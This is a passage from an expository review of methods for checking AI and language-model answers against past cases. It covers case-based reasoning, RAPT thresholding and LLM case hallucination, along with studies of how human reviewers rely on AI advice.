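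An operator can cover both kinds of doubt with two rules. The first flags an answer when its trust score is low, meaning that nearby cases have a different answer. The second flags a problem, whatever the black box answered, when the distance to its nearest case is greater than it was for, say, 99 per cent of past problems. The second rule would send about 1 per cent of ordinary problems to a reviewer, and a sudden rise above that rate would be a sign that the problems have changed.

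## Checking language-model answers against cases

Organisations now use large language models for many tasks they used to give to classifiers, such as sorting documents or judging how urgently a patient needs care. Checking these models' answers against past cases raises two new difficulties. First, prices and categories are easy to compare, but free text has no ready-made solution distance. Second, developers often put similar cases into the model's prompt, and the model's answer is then no longer independent of them.

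### Measuring the distance between two texts

The crudest measures compare wording. Weber, Rauch and Amin, in *Decision Making in LLMs*, break two texts into overlapping three-letter sequences and count the changes needed to turn one list of sequences into the other. This suited their purpose, which was to find out whether a model merely repeats itself when a user asks why its advice would work. It would be a poor check on answers, because "Approve the loan" and "Do not approve the loan" share most of their letters but have opposite meanings. "The applicant qualifies" also means much the same as "Approve the loan", though the wording is quite different.

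Embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that related meanings lie close together, handle paraphrase better. But a plausible false statement can also lie close to a true one. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) therefore use different comparisons for different kinds of content. Their system, HAIMEDA, drafts damage reports on medical devices and compares each draft with the data the expert entered. It matches dates, numbers and identifiers by fixed rules, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date. It compares whole statements by combining five measures of similarity.

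When the researchers planted errors in test reports, the system detected 83 per cent of the false dates, numbers and identifiers, 76 per cent of the false phrases and 72 per cent of the invented statements. It detected only 65 per cent of the statements they had removed. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how much checking these detections required. In a small trial with one expert and six reports, HAIMEDA halved the writing time but doubled the final review time, reducing total working time by 30 per cent.

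HAIMEDA compares a report with facts about the same device. A past case concerns a different device, so its date and serial number should differ, and only the conclusion is worth comparing. The simplest way to compare conclusions is to make the model end its answer in a fixed form, such as "repair" or "replace". For an urgency score from 1 to 5, the solution distance is the difference between the model's score and the past case's score, divided by 4. This method ignores the model's reasoning but makes the comparison reliable.

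### Cases before the answer and cases after it

Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up relevant documents and giving them to a language model together with the question. *CBR-RAG* (2024) does this with cases to improve a model's answers to legal questions. A check instead uses the cases after the model has answered without them, comparing their solution with the model's answer.

An invented example shows how much the order matters. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and a case-based reasoner answers 800 correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 260 questions, of which the model gets 80 wrong and 180 right. Now suppose the model sees the case-based answer first and sometimes adopts it.

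| What the model sees and does | Right answers | Flags | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see the case | 900 | 260 | 80 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Sees the case, adopts its answer in half of all conflicts | 850 | 130 | 40 | 110 | 12.6% |
| Sees the case, adopts 75% of the right corrections and 10% of the wrong ones | 942 | 182 | 20 | 38 | 4.6% |

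In the last row, the model uses the cases well and gets 42 more answers right, but the number of errors that pass the check almost doubles, rising by 18. The check misses an error when both answers are wrong, and a misleading case makes this more likely. Reviewers have 78 fewer answers to check. If they correct every error they see, showing the cases first is better only when preventing a missed error is worth less than about 4.3 reviews.

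An operator can use cases both to check a language model's answer and to improve it. The operator records the model's answer before giving it any cases, compares that answer with the case-based reasoner's, and only then lets the model revise its own. The flag for disagreement should depend on the first answer, because a revised answer may agree with the case only because the model copied it. Yin and Leake (2026) tested a case-based component that gives a language model feedback on its errors. One round of feedback often improved the answers, but further rounds brought no consistent benefit.

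Keeping cases out of the prompt does not guarantee an independent check either. A model may have trained on published court decisions, for example, and a check that uses the same decisions would then miss any mistakes the model learned from them. A firm's private records are less likely to have this problem.

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, also argue for separating producing an answer from verifying it. In one example, a language model reads the briefs in a US Supreme Court dispute and maps 40 arguments, with 92 links showing which arguments attack or support others. A short program then confirms that every link joins two arguments on the map. This checks the form of the answer, but a lawyer still has to judge its content. The model also wrote the checking program, and the printed version outputs a message that the arguments are in a consistent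 order without testing the order. A past case with a known outcome can test more than form, if the outcome comes from a source other than the model.

### Models that choose and alter cases

A language model could in principle both pick the most similar case and adapt its solution. Wilkerson and Leake tried this in 2024 with hospital triage. Each case recorded seven facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and main complaint, along with an urgency score from 1 to 5. Without any cases, ChatGPT and Meta's open model Llama 2 each gave the recorded score for 28 per cent of test patients. When a conventional nearest-neighbour search supplied the closest case, ChatGPT got 60 per cent right and Llama 2 got 56 per cent.

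The models did worse when they had to pick the case themselves from a list of ten. Jayawardena, in *Retrieval-Augmented Case-Based Reasoning for Trustworthy Document Understanding at Scale*, reports that they chose the same case as the conventional search 20 to 28 per cent of the time. The researchers' later summary gives a wider range, 4 to 32 per cent. Both ranges are low, given that picking at random would have matched 10 per cent of the time. The conventional search isn't necessarily right about which case is most similar, but the models were more accurate with its choices than with their own.

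The language models also misquoted the cases. *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair*, Wilkerson and Leake's 2025 follow-up, reports that Llama 2 seldom did this, but that the newer Llama 3 altered at least one detail in 32 per cent of the cases it picked as most similar. When the prompt also asked for the second most similar case, the model altered 68 per cent of those. For example, it might change a patient's heart rate or blood pressure and then base its answer on the altered case. Running the same prompt again removed at most half of these errors.

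The researchers therefore wrote a program that compares each case the model returns with the original list. If most but not all of the details match an original, the program sends the model the correct record, points out the differences and requests a correction. If no original is close, it prompts the model to choose again. After three failed attempts, it marks the answer for human review. The share of altered cases fell by 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the prompt and the randomness setting, to at most 12 per cent.

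But accuracy was lower with the program than without it in 13 of the 15 combinations of prompt and setting. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that some of the invented cases may have been useful as artificial additions to the case base. Chance could also explain the lower accuracy, because there were only 25 test patients. The largest drop at the least random setting, from 40 to 28 per cent, is a difference of three patients.

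A check on answers can easily avoid misquotation by using a conventional search to retrieve the case and display the stored record. Neither the comparison nor the reviewer then depends on the model's version of the case. Llama 3 also dates from 2024, and current models may well copy ten short records more reliably. However, verifying the quotation does not verify the answer, since a model can quote a case perfectly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. This result should still hold for newer models.

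*Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models* (Bach, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) is a manifesto by 16 researchers, including Wilkerson and Leake. It sets out an agenda for the field and proposes using each method to make up for the other's weaknesses. According to Jayawardena, one of the 16, it names validating the output of combined systems as a key open challenge, along with dependable external retrieval and accurate adaptation through prompts.

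### RAPT: learning from a model's errors on similar documents

In *RAPT*, Jayawardena, Wiratunga and colleagues (2026) use cases after a model has scored a document but before the system settles on an answer. They address multi-label classification, in which one document can belong to several categories. For example, a scanned file from a waste company might be both a waste transfer note and a hazardous waste note. The classifier scores every label, and the system assigns those whose scores reach a threshold. It is common to use a threshold of 0.5 for every label, but a score of 0.4 may be high for a rare label and low for a common one.

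RAPT (Retrieval-Augmented Post-hoc Thresholding) leaves the classifier unchanged and builds a case base from the classifier's training documents. Each case holds the document, the classifier's internal representation of it, the scores and the true labels. For a new document, RAPT retrieves the cases with the most similar internal representations, ten by default.

It first corrects the new document's scores. Write $\hat y_q$ for the classifier's score for one label on the new document, $\hat y_i$ for its score on neighbour $i$, $y_i$ for the truth about that neighbour (1 if the label applies and 0 if not) and $w_i$ for the neighbour's similarity. The published formula adds two corrections to the neighbour's score, but terms cancel and leave

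$$\text{corrected score} = \hat y_q + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

RAPT adjusts the classifier's score for a label by the classifier's average error on similar documents, raising the score if the classifier tended to score the label too low on them and lowering it if too high.

The threshold also comes from the neighbours, in one of two ways. AvgCount takes the weighted average of how many true labels the neighbours have, rounds it down, and accepts that many of the highest-scoring labels. Rank Calibration finds, for each neighbour, the lowest score the classifier gave to a true label, and uses the weighted average of these scores as the threshold.

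Suppose that a new document has three equally similar neighbours (again, the figures are invented).

| | Transfer note | Hazardous waste note | Email | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Transfer, hazardous |
| Neighbour B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Transfer, hazardous |
| Neighbour C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Transfer |
| New document, original scores | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Unknown |
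| New document, corrected scores | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Unknown |

A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the original scores would accept only "transfer note". The classifier's score for "hazardous waste note" was 0.5 too low on A, 0.6 too low on B and 0.2 too high on C, so the average correction of +0.3 raises the score to 0.7. The neighbours have 2, 2 and 1 true labels, an average of 1.67, which AvgCount rounds down to 1, so it still accepts only "transfer note". Rank Calibration averages the neighbours' lowest scores on true labels (0.5, 0.4 and 0.6) to get a threshold of 0.5, so it accepts both labels.

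### Where RAPT helped

The researchers tested RAPT on documents from WM Nicol, a Scottish transport and waste-management firm, and on six public collections. They compared it with three static methods: a threshold of 0.5, a single tuned threshold, and a tuned threshold for each label. They used 25 versions of the classifiers on each of the seven collections, and the better RAPT method beat the best static one in 130 of the 175 combinations (74.3 per cent).

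They measured success by F1, which combines the share of accepted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system accepts. A perfect score is 1. Macro-F1 weights rare and common labels equally, while micro-F1 counts every labelling decision equally and so depends mostly on common labels. The 74.3 per cent refers to macro-F1. The table shows some of the results for WM Nicol, with the best method of each kind.

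| Classifier | Macro-F1, static | Macro-F1, RAPT | Micro-F1, static | Micro-F1, RAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 0.847 | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fully trained on the task | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.857 | 0.851 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, fully trained on the task | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| BERT-base, not trained on the task | 0.194 | 0.631 | 0.242 | 0.789 |

The prototypical network, which compares a document with an average example of each label, did best. However, it had an easier test than the other models in the table, because it chose only among labels for which it had just seen examples. For the fully trained DeBERTa models, RAPT improved macro-F1 slightly but lowered micro-F1, so it improved results on rare labels but worsened them on common ones.

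The untrained model gains so much because its corrected scores come almost entirely from the neighbours. If a classifier gives a label nearly the same score on every document, $\hat y_q$ and $\hat y_i$ cancel in the formula, and the corrected score is just the weighted share of neighbours that have the label. Of the 175 combinations, 98 used models with no training on the task or with only their final layer trained, so the gain for a good classifier is likely to be much smaller than the overall average of 0.093 in macro-F1.

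At the other extreme, a classifier that fits its training documents perfectly makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero. A case base of documents that the classifier did not train on might therefore work better, as with twin systems.

Among the WM Nicol documents, the researchers found 19 to which RAPT had added a false label because that label often accompanies the true one. Staff often bundle hazardous waste notes with other waste documents, so the neighbours tend to have both labels. Rank Calibration avoided 9 of the 19 errors. In a few other cases, the neighbours of a purchase order written like an email were real emails, so RAPT wrongly moved its scores towards "email".

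These mistakes are more serious because RAPT corrects answers rather than only flagging them. Nobody has to approve the change, so a false "hazardous" label can go straight to the next stage of processing. RAPT's gains therefore don't show how well it would work as a check.

An operator could use RAPT as a checker by keeping the labels from the static threshold and flagging each document for which RAPT gives different labels. A suitable solution distance is the number of labels that appear in only one of the two sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. In the example, "transfer" against "transfer and hazardous" gives a distance of 1/2. The check would be only partly independent, because RAPT uses the classifier's scores and measure of similarity, though the neighbours' true labels add outside evidence.

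### The extension to language models and its use at WM Nicol

Jayawardena has since extended the method to language models, which don't usually give a reliable score for each label. The system prompts the model for one, for instance as a percentage or on a five-point scale, and then corrects it using the errors on similar documents, as before. It can also show the model how many labels similar documents have, how common each label is among them and what threshold they suggest, then let the model revise its answer. With this second method, the model receives evidence from the cases before giving its final answer, so later agreement with those cases would only weakly confirm that answer.

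The best combination of the two reached a micro-F1 of 0.803 and a macro-F1 of 0.737 on WM Nicol's documents. In the original experiments, the language model Qwen3-32B scored only 0.441 and 0.375 with five examples per label, but the researchers had replaced the label names with anonymous codes, so it couldn't use most of what it knew about them. With the real names and no examples, it scored 0.613 and 0.522. The extended method scores clearly higher than that, but still lower than the much smaller DeBERTa-v3-large with RAPT.

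At WM Nicol, the labels decide which program extracts the details from each document. A reviewer then sees the document next to the extracted fields, each with a confidence value, and approves or overrides them. Jayawardena writes that verified documents become new cases, so the case base keeps up with changes in the firm's paperwork without anyone retraining the model. The paper lists growing the case base in production among the remaining work, so this step may not yet be fully in use. It gives no figures for the reviewers' error rate or the time they spend reviewing.

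Adding approved documents to the case base also risks repeating errors. If a reviewer misses a false "hazardous" label, the document is added with that label and makes the same mistake more likely on the next similar document. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues mention a related problem from a separate study, in which experts repeatedly corrected a language-model system. By the second round, the most common error was overcorrection, as the expert and the system each adjusted too far in response to the other. Auditing a random sample of approved documents before they are added would give an estimate of how many false labels reviewers are missing.

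### Extracting factors for precedent reasoning

Precedent reasoning infers an outcome from the factors in past decisions. It avoids the problem of comparing texts by comparing lists of factors, but someone first has to find those factors in the text. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find them in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*.

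They used a different rule from a fortiori reasoning. A past case is relevant only if the new case has all of its factors, and a more specific relevant case can override a less specific one. Suppose a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, but approved one with a limited history, a low income and a long record of employment. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval isn't relevant, because the new applicant has neither a low income nor a long record of employment, so the rejection decides the case. If no past case determines the outcome, a default applies.

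The system asks the language model whether the new applicant's factors cover everything in a past case's description and, if so, which of those factors appear in the description. A conventional program then applies the rule. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on invented credit-card applications with up to ten factors. For comparison, they gave each model all the cases in a single prompt and asked for the outcome.

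| Factors in the new case | Past cases that are relevant, on average | Correct outcomes, extraction and rule | Correct outcomes, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.25% | 24–46% | 42–76% |
| 8 | 25% | 62–74% | 34–66% |
| 10 | 100% | 96–100% | 0–90% |

The ranges cover both models, both default outcomes and, for the single prompt, two sets of instructions. An outcome is "correct" if it matches what the rule would give with perfectly extracted factors.

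Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal rules become more important as the number of factors grows. But more factors also made the test easier in one respect. The models tended to call past cases relevant when they weren't, which does no harm when all ten factors are present, because every past case is then relevant. With six factors present, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, so the same bias brings in precedents that shouldn't count, and the system did worse than tossing a coin.

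Even for relevant cases, the models extracted the right factors only about 80 per cent of the time. The test used only descriptions from which a model had already extracted the right factors once, so real files would probably be harder. In a precedent check, one misread factor can create a false contradiction or hide a real one. It would be safer to extract the factors of each past case once, have a person confirm them and store the result, although the system would then lose the advantage of needing no preparation. The extraction should also use a different model from the one under review, because a model that misreads a payslip when deciding on a loan may misread it again when listing the factors.

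### Asking a second language model

A second language model is easier to set up as a checker because it needs no case base. It can also read any text and judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The main objection is that its errors may be correlated with those of the first model, as Kim and colleagues found even between models from different companies. For a similar reason, Sigloch and Benzmüller decided against letting a language model verify its own reports, since the biases that lead the model to invent something can also lead it to accept the invention. Jayawardena cites a survey of self-correction which found that a model's feedback on its own answers can make them worse, and that feedback based on outside evidence is more reliable.

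McConomy and colleagues tested self-criticism by language models in an experiment presented at a workshop in August 2026. Three models read descriptions of AI systems in the property business and picked the ten most relevant risks from a list of 87. The score was the share of an expert's five most important risks that appeared among the ten. In one condition, the model proposed risks, criticised them in the role of a sceptic, replied to the criticism and then produced a final list.

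| Model | No set procedure | With a sceptic | Checking each risk's conditions against the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Grok | 53% | 51% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 48% | No usable output |

The sceptic didn't help any of the models. It accepted only explicit evidence in the text, so it rejected risks that a reader would have to infer. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that criticism does harm. The last column shows a procedure inspired by case-based reasoning, which helped Grok a lot but didn't help the other two. A single expert, who was also the lead researcher, chose the important risks before seeing any answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are no longer current. Each model criticised itself, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a different model would do as the critic.

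None of these experiments compares a second model with a case-based check on the same answers. The case-based check has an advantage where the right answer depends on local practice, such as how WM Nicol labels bundled waste documents, because a general model has no information about it. If the firm has no similar past cases, the second model has the advantage. Running times can also differ greatly. On the same graphics processor, Qwen3-32B took 27 to 48 seconds to classify a document, while the smaller classifiers with RAPT took less than a quarter of a second.

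The two can also work together, with the second model only checking whether the first model's answer agrees with the solution of the retrieved case. Its mistakes then matter less. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the earlier example were free text, and the second model misjudged 5 per cent of the comparisons at random. It would miss 13 of the 260 real conflicts and flag 37 false ones. Reviewers would check 284 answers instead of 260 and catch 77 of the 100 errors instead of 80.

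## Studies of people who judge answers with the help of cases

The earlier cost calculations assumed values for $r$, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects, and $s$, the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Experiments can measure both. Researchers usually report over-reliance, the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that people reject. For yes-or-no questions, over-reliance is $1-r$ and under-reliance is $s$.

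Over-reliance can be high even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

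Studies define over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first decides correctly and then switches to wrong advice, which excludes anyone who would have made the same mistake alone. The broader definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice, suits a check better, because an accepted error does the same damage whatever the reviewer would have decided without the advice.

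### Conviction, trust and detection

To measure whether similar cases help people notice wrong answers, researchers have to include answers they know to be wrong and record what people do with them. Asking people for their opinions is not enough. A buyer who sees a valuation of 400,000 next to a similar house that sold for 410,000 may find the comparison convincing and say she would trust the system again. Neither response shows whether she would have noticed if the valuation had been 90,000 too high.

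Trust and behaviour can move in opposite directions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some versions of an AI adviser than in a standard scoring rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore measures separately how often people use an AI system's predictions and how much they say they rely on it.

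Many studies of explanations measure only attitudes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, reports that example-based explanations, the subject of 11 studies, had the most consistently positive results. The strongest of these studies, according to the review, had 118 participants and compared artificially altered images with maps of the important pixels. The altered images scored higher on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. This is good evidence that people prefer the altered images, but weaker evidence that they would catch more errors with them.

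### Similar cases and misread digits

Ford, Kenny and Keane (*Play MNIST For Me!*, 2020) tested whether seeing similar cases changes how people judge a wrong answer. They recruited 349 people online for two experiments and showed them handwritten digits with a neural network's classification of each. Some participants also saw the three most similar training images, which a twin system had found using the network's weights. The others saw three unrelated digits. Everyone rated how much they agreed that each classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

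| | Share of errors shown | Wrong readings, unrelated digits | Wrong readings, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (165 people) | 3%, 30% or 60% | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Second experiment (184 people) | 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% | 1.24 | 1.40 |

Similar cases made people judge errors slightly less harshly, but the average rating stayed close to "strongly disagree". Ratings of correct readings hardly changed. The digits were easy to read, so participants didn't need the cases to see that a 6 was not a 0. A reviewer who can't tell the right answer by looking might be more easily swayed, but these experiments didn't test that.

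The cases affected how people judged individual errors but had no significant effect on trust in the system, which depended on how many errors people saw. In the second experiment, people who saw an error rate of 4 per cent reported more confidence in the system than those who saw 12 per cent or more.

Ford and colleagues also found that people who saw more errors rated each error as slightly more correct, a result they call counter-intuitive. In the first experiment, the average rating rose from 1.23 with 3 per cent errors to 1.99 with 60 per cent. This may be partly due to chance in which items were chosen, since 3 per cent of 30 digits is a single error, which may have been unusually obvious.

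### Why a supporting case can mislead

If the search is limited to cases with the black box's answer, it always finds one that is closest to the problem, so finding one is no evidence that the answer is right. How similar the case is to the problem may be some evidence, but not much when the categories look alike. For example, two species of tern can be so similar that a photograph of one seems to confirm its name as the answer for a bird of the other species.

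Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a remedy with 60 people who were not bird experts. Each person saw 30 photographs, each with the species an AI system had predicted, and accepted or rejected each prediction. Of these participants, 33 also saw five similar birds of the predicted species. The other 27 saw one similar bird from each of the system's five most probable species, so they could compare the prediction with the alternatives.

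| Cases shown | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five birds of the predicted species | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| One bird from each of five species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

Showing the rival species more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, but they also rejected more than twice as many right predictions. The rival cases still helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, beyond making them more suspicious in general. People who saw the rival species rejected 20 per cent of the right predictions and caught 49 per cent of the errors. If people who saw only the predicted species had rejected further predictions at random until they had also rejected 20 per cent of the right ones, they would have caught about 32 per cent of the errors.

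The value of the reviews depends on how many of the reviewed answers are wrong. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but the AI system was right on 88.6 per cent of the full test set. The next table applies the measured acceptance and rejection rates to other proportions of right and wrong answers. The middle row uses the share of errors among flagged answers in the earlier loan example with independent errors.

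| Share of reviewed answers that are wrong | Correct if everyone accepts everything | Correct with cases from the predicted species | Correct with cases from five species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (no flags, everything reviewed) | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 23% (flagged answers in the loan example) | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| 40% | 60% | 64% | 68% |

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, both displays do more harm than good with reviewers like these unless at least 29 per cent of the reviewed answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is worse, a lower share is enough. When 23 per cent of the answers are wrong, the five-species display is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, not counting the reviewer's time.

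A good flag would therefore make conflicting cases more useful, because more of the answers that people see would be wrong. The calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way whatever the share of errors, though they might well become more suspicious if they knew a system had flagged the answer. It also counts every rejected error as a success, although someone still has to find the right species.

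### Showing a supporting and a conflicting case together

In *Cases are King*, Gates and colleagues tested bracketing cases like those proposed for COBB with 89 participants, most with a scientific or technical background. A case-based reasoner predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each participant judged 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, without knowing which.

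The researchers rotated four displays: the most similar case alone, that case with a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison written in sentences, and the pair of cases with opposite outcomes. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it gave good information about the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they expected to trust the system's future decisions.

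The pair scored worst, although Gates and colleagues had expected it to score better than the single case because it gives more information. It averaged about 0.3 to 0.4 points less than the table on the three questions. The single case also beat it on convincingness and trust, and on all three questions once the researchers adjusted for whether the prediction was correct and how similar the case was. Participants still rated the pair favourably on average.

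A display that makes explanations less convincing may be better for checking predictions. This task has only two possible outcomes, so whenever the prediction was wrong, the conflicting case had the correct outcome. Participants who found the explanation less convincing on those trials were responding sensibly. But if showing the pair lowered ratings equally for right and wrong predictions, it only made people more doubtful. Gates and colleagues don't report each display's effect separately for right and wrong predictions, and participants didn't have to accept or reject any predictions. They found that correctness affected ratings overall, and wrong predictions appear to have been rated lower, though they don't draw that conclusion.

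In a study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh, a conflicting case helped when people already thought a recommendation was wrong, but had little effect overall. The medical-imaging review describes a test of a "judicial" display, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis. Participants made more accurate diagnoses with this display than with a single prediction, but there were only ten of them.

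These results suggest that showing a conflicting case helps people find errors and makes the system less persuasive. A designer who chose displays by user ratings would probably leave such cases out.

### Showing the model's record on similar cases

Seeing that the black box got a past case wrong can also warn a reviewer. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people saw an AI prediction along with two similar examples and the AI's predictions for them. In one task they predicted a person's income, and in the other they predicted a profession from a short biography. In both tasks, they were more accurate with examples than with explanations based on feature importance.

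When participants correctly overrode the AI, it had often misclassified both similar examples. If it had misclassified only one, they considered more carefully how similar the examples were. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies of the two examples, both professors. This supports the earlier suggestion that a twin system should keep the cases its network misclassified.

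Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label images correctly. People predicted better when they also saw the images that the network's lower layers represented as most similar. But there were signs that these similar images also influenced how people classified the image themselves. A reviewer who adopts the network's measure of similarity is a less independent check on it.

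### Choosing cases that people find similar

The cases that a network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowd workers which of two images looked more like a reference image. They collected 4,000 judgements about butterflies and moths and 2,000 about chest X-rays.

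They then trained a network to classify the images and match these judgements at the same time. Let $x$ be the reference image, $x^+$ the one that a person found more similar, $x^-$ the other, and $d$ the distance inside the network. The quantity that training reduces is

$$\lambda\,(\text{classification loss}) + (1-\lambda)\sum \max\bigl(d(x,x^+) - d(x,x^-) + 1,\; 0\bigr)$$

Each term in the sum is zero when $x^-$ is at least one unit further from $x$ than $x^+$ is. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the two aims equal weight.

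In the main test, new participants classified images using one example from each of the two classes, without seeing the network's answer. The table shows the share of images they classified correctly.

| How the researchers chose the examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Closest in each class, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
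| Closest in each class, network trained on human judgements too | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary network classified 97 per cent of both kinds of image correctly by itself, but the examples it chose for butterflies and moths were less useful to people than random examples. An accurate network may rely on details that people don't notice. On X-rays, the examples that took account of human judgements raised participants' accuracy by 15 percentage points, although they had no medical training.

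Even these participants were much less accurate than the network, so they could be useful only as a second opinion, like a weaker case-based reasoner. The experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, because no participant saw the network's answer.

Liu and colleagues also showed people the closest example from the class that the network predicted, alongside the furthest example from the other class. This raised accuracy to 97.8 per cent on butterflies and moths and 90.0 per cent on X-rays, because it steers people towards the network's answer, which was nearly always right. It also steers them towards the wrong answer when the network makes a mistake. Liu and colleagues used the method only to test their measure of similarity, and warn that it would probably cause over-reliance in practice.

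They also object to choosing examples with a separate model of how people judge similarity, because the examples would then persuade people without reflecting how the classifier reached its answer. This objection doesn't apply when the examples are used to check the answer. A check benefits from a separate measure of similarity, as long as the search covers every possible answer and not just the predicted one.

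### How people respond to a second opinion

The experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) come closest to testing a flag for disagreement. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's answer, while three other groups also saw the opinion of a crowd worker who had judged the reviews independently.

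The three groups saw opinions from workers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report.

| Workers' overall agreement with the AI | Workers' own accuracy | Disagreed when the AI was right / wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 18% / 40% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 52% | 49% / 53% | 1.09 |
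| 30% | 42% | 69% / 73% | 1.06 |

Only the workers who often agreed with the AI gave useful second opinions. A disagreement from either of the other groups was almost no evidence of an error, and the workers who seldom agreed were less accurate than a coin toss. By comparison, the case-based reasoner in the loan example had a likelihood ratio of 5.7. We can therefore learn from the experiment how people respond to disagreement, but little about how they would do with a good second opinion.

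All three kinds of opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and none significantly changed overall accuracy. With the most useful opinions, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. That means each person rejected an average of 0.6 more wrong answers and 0.9 more right ones across 20 film reviews. At these rates, the opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time.

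In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, when a worker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, people's odds of following the AI were about 30 per cent of those in the control group. The effect was almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so people seem to have treated disagreement as a reason for doubt without working out who was right. Agreement did not make people follow the AI more.

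A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same workers' opinions but told some participants that the opinions came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference. Two of the four groups that saw a second opinion were significantly less accurate than the control group.

In the third experiment, 336 people either received no second opinions or could request them. Only 75 of the people with this option used it. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 who requested opinions from the more useful workers with similar people in the control group. Over-reliance was 47 per cent among the 31 and 61 per cent among the similar people, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was not significantly different, at 73 per cent compared with 69. These results are encouraging,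 but the groups were small and people chose whether to ask. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

Lu and colleagues suggest showing second opinions only when the AI is likely to be wrong, and giving reasons for them so that people can judge which side is right. Pairing the AI with a case-based reasoner would do both, by showing the retrieved cases when the solution distance is large.

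### The missing test of the complete pairing

None of these experiments tests a system that compares a black box's answer with a case-based one, flags large differences and gives reviewers the conflicting cases. Lu and colleagues studied disagreement but did not include cases, while Nguyen and colleagues studied conflicting cases but did not flag differences. An earlier system by Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle showed a conflicting case only when confidence was below a threshold, rather than in response to disagreement with a black box, and the study had just 12 participants. A usability test with bank analysts, described in the next section, involved realistic work but was also small.

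User tests are rare in this field. Gates and Leake quote Keane and Kenny's finding that fewer than five papers on twin systems included an adequate test with users. Gates and Leake also surveyed 16 projects on explaining case-based reasoners themselves and found that five had run user tests, one of them with only two experts.

A test of the complete pairing would also have to account for how flagging raises the share of wrong answers a reviewer sees. In the loan example, the black box is wrong on 5 per cent of all answers but on 23 per cent of those that reach the reviewer. Ford and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a classifier over smaller differences than this. Reviewers who see only flagged answers may think the black box is much less accurate than it is, and reject too many of its right answers.

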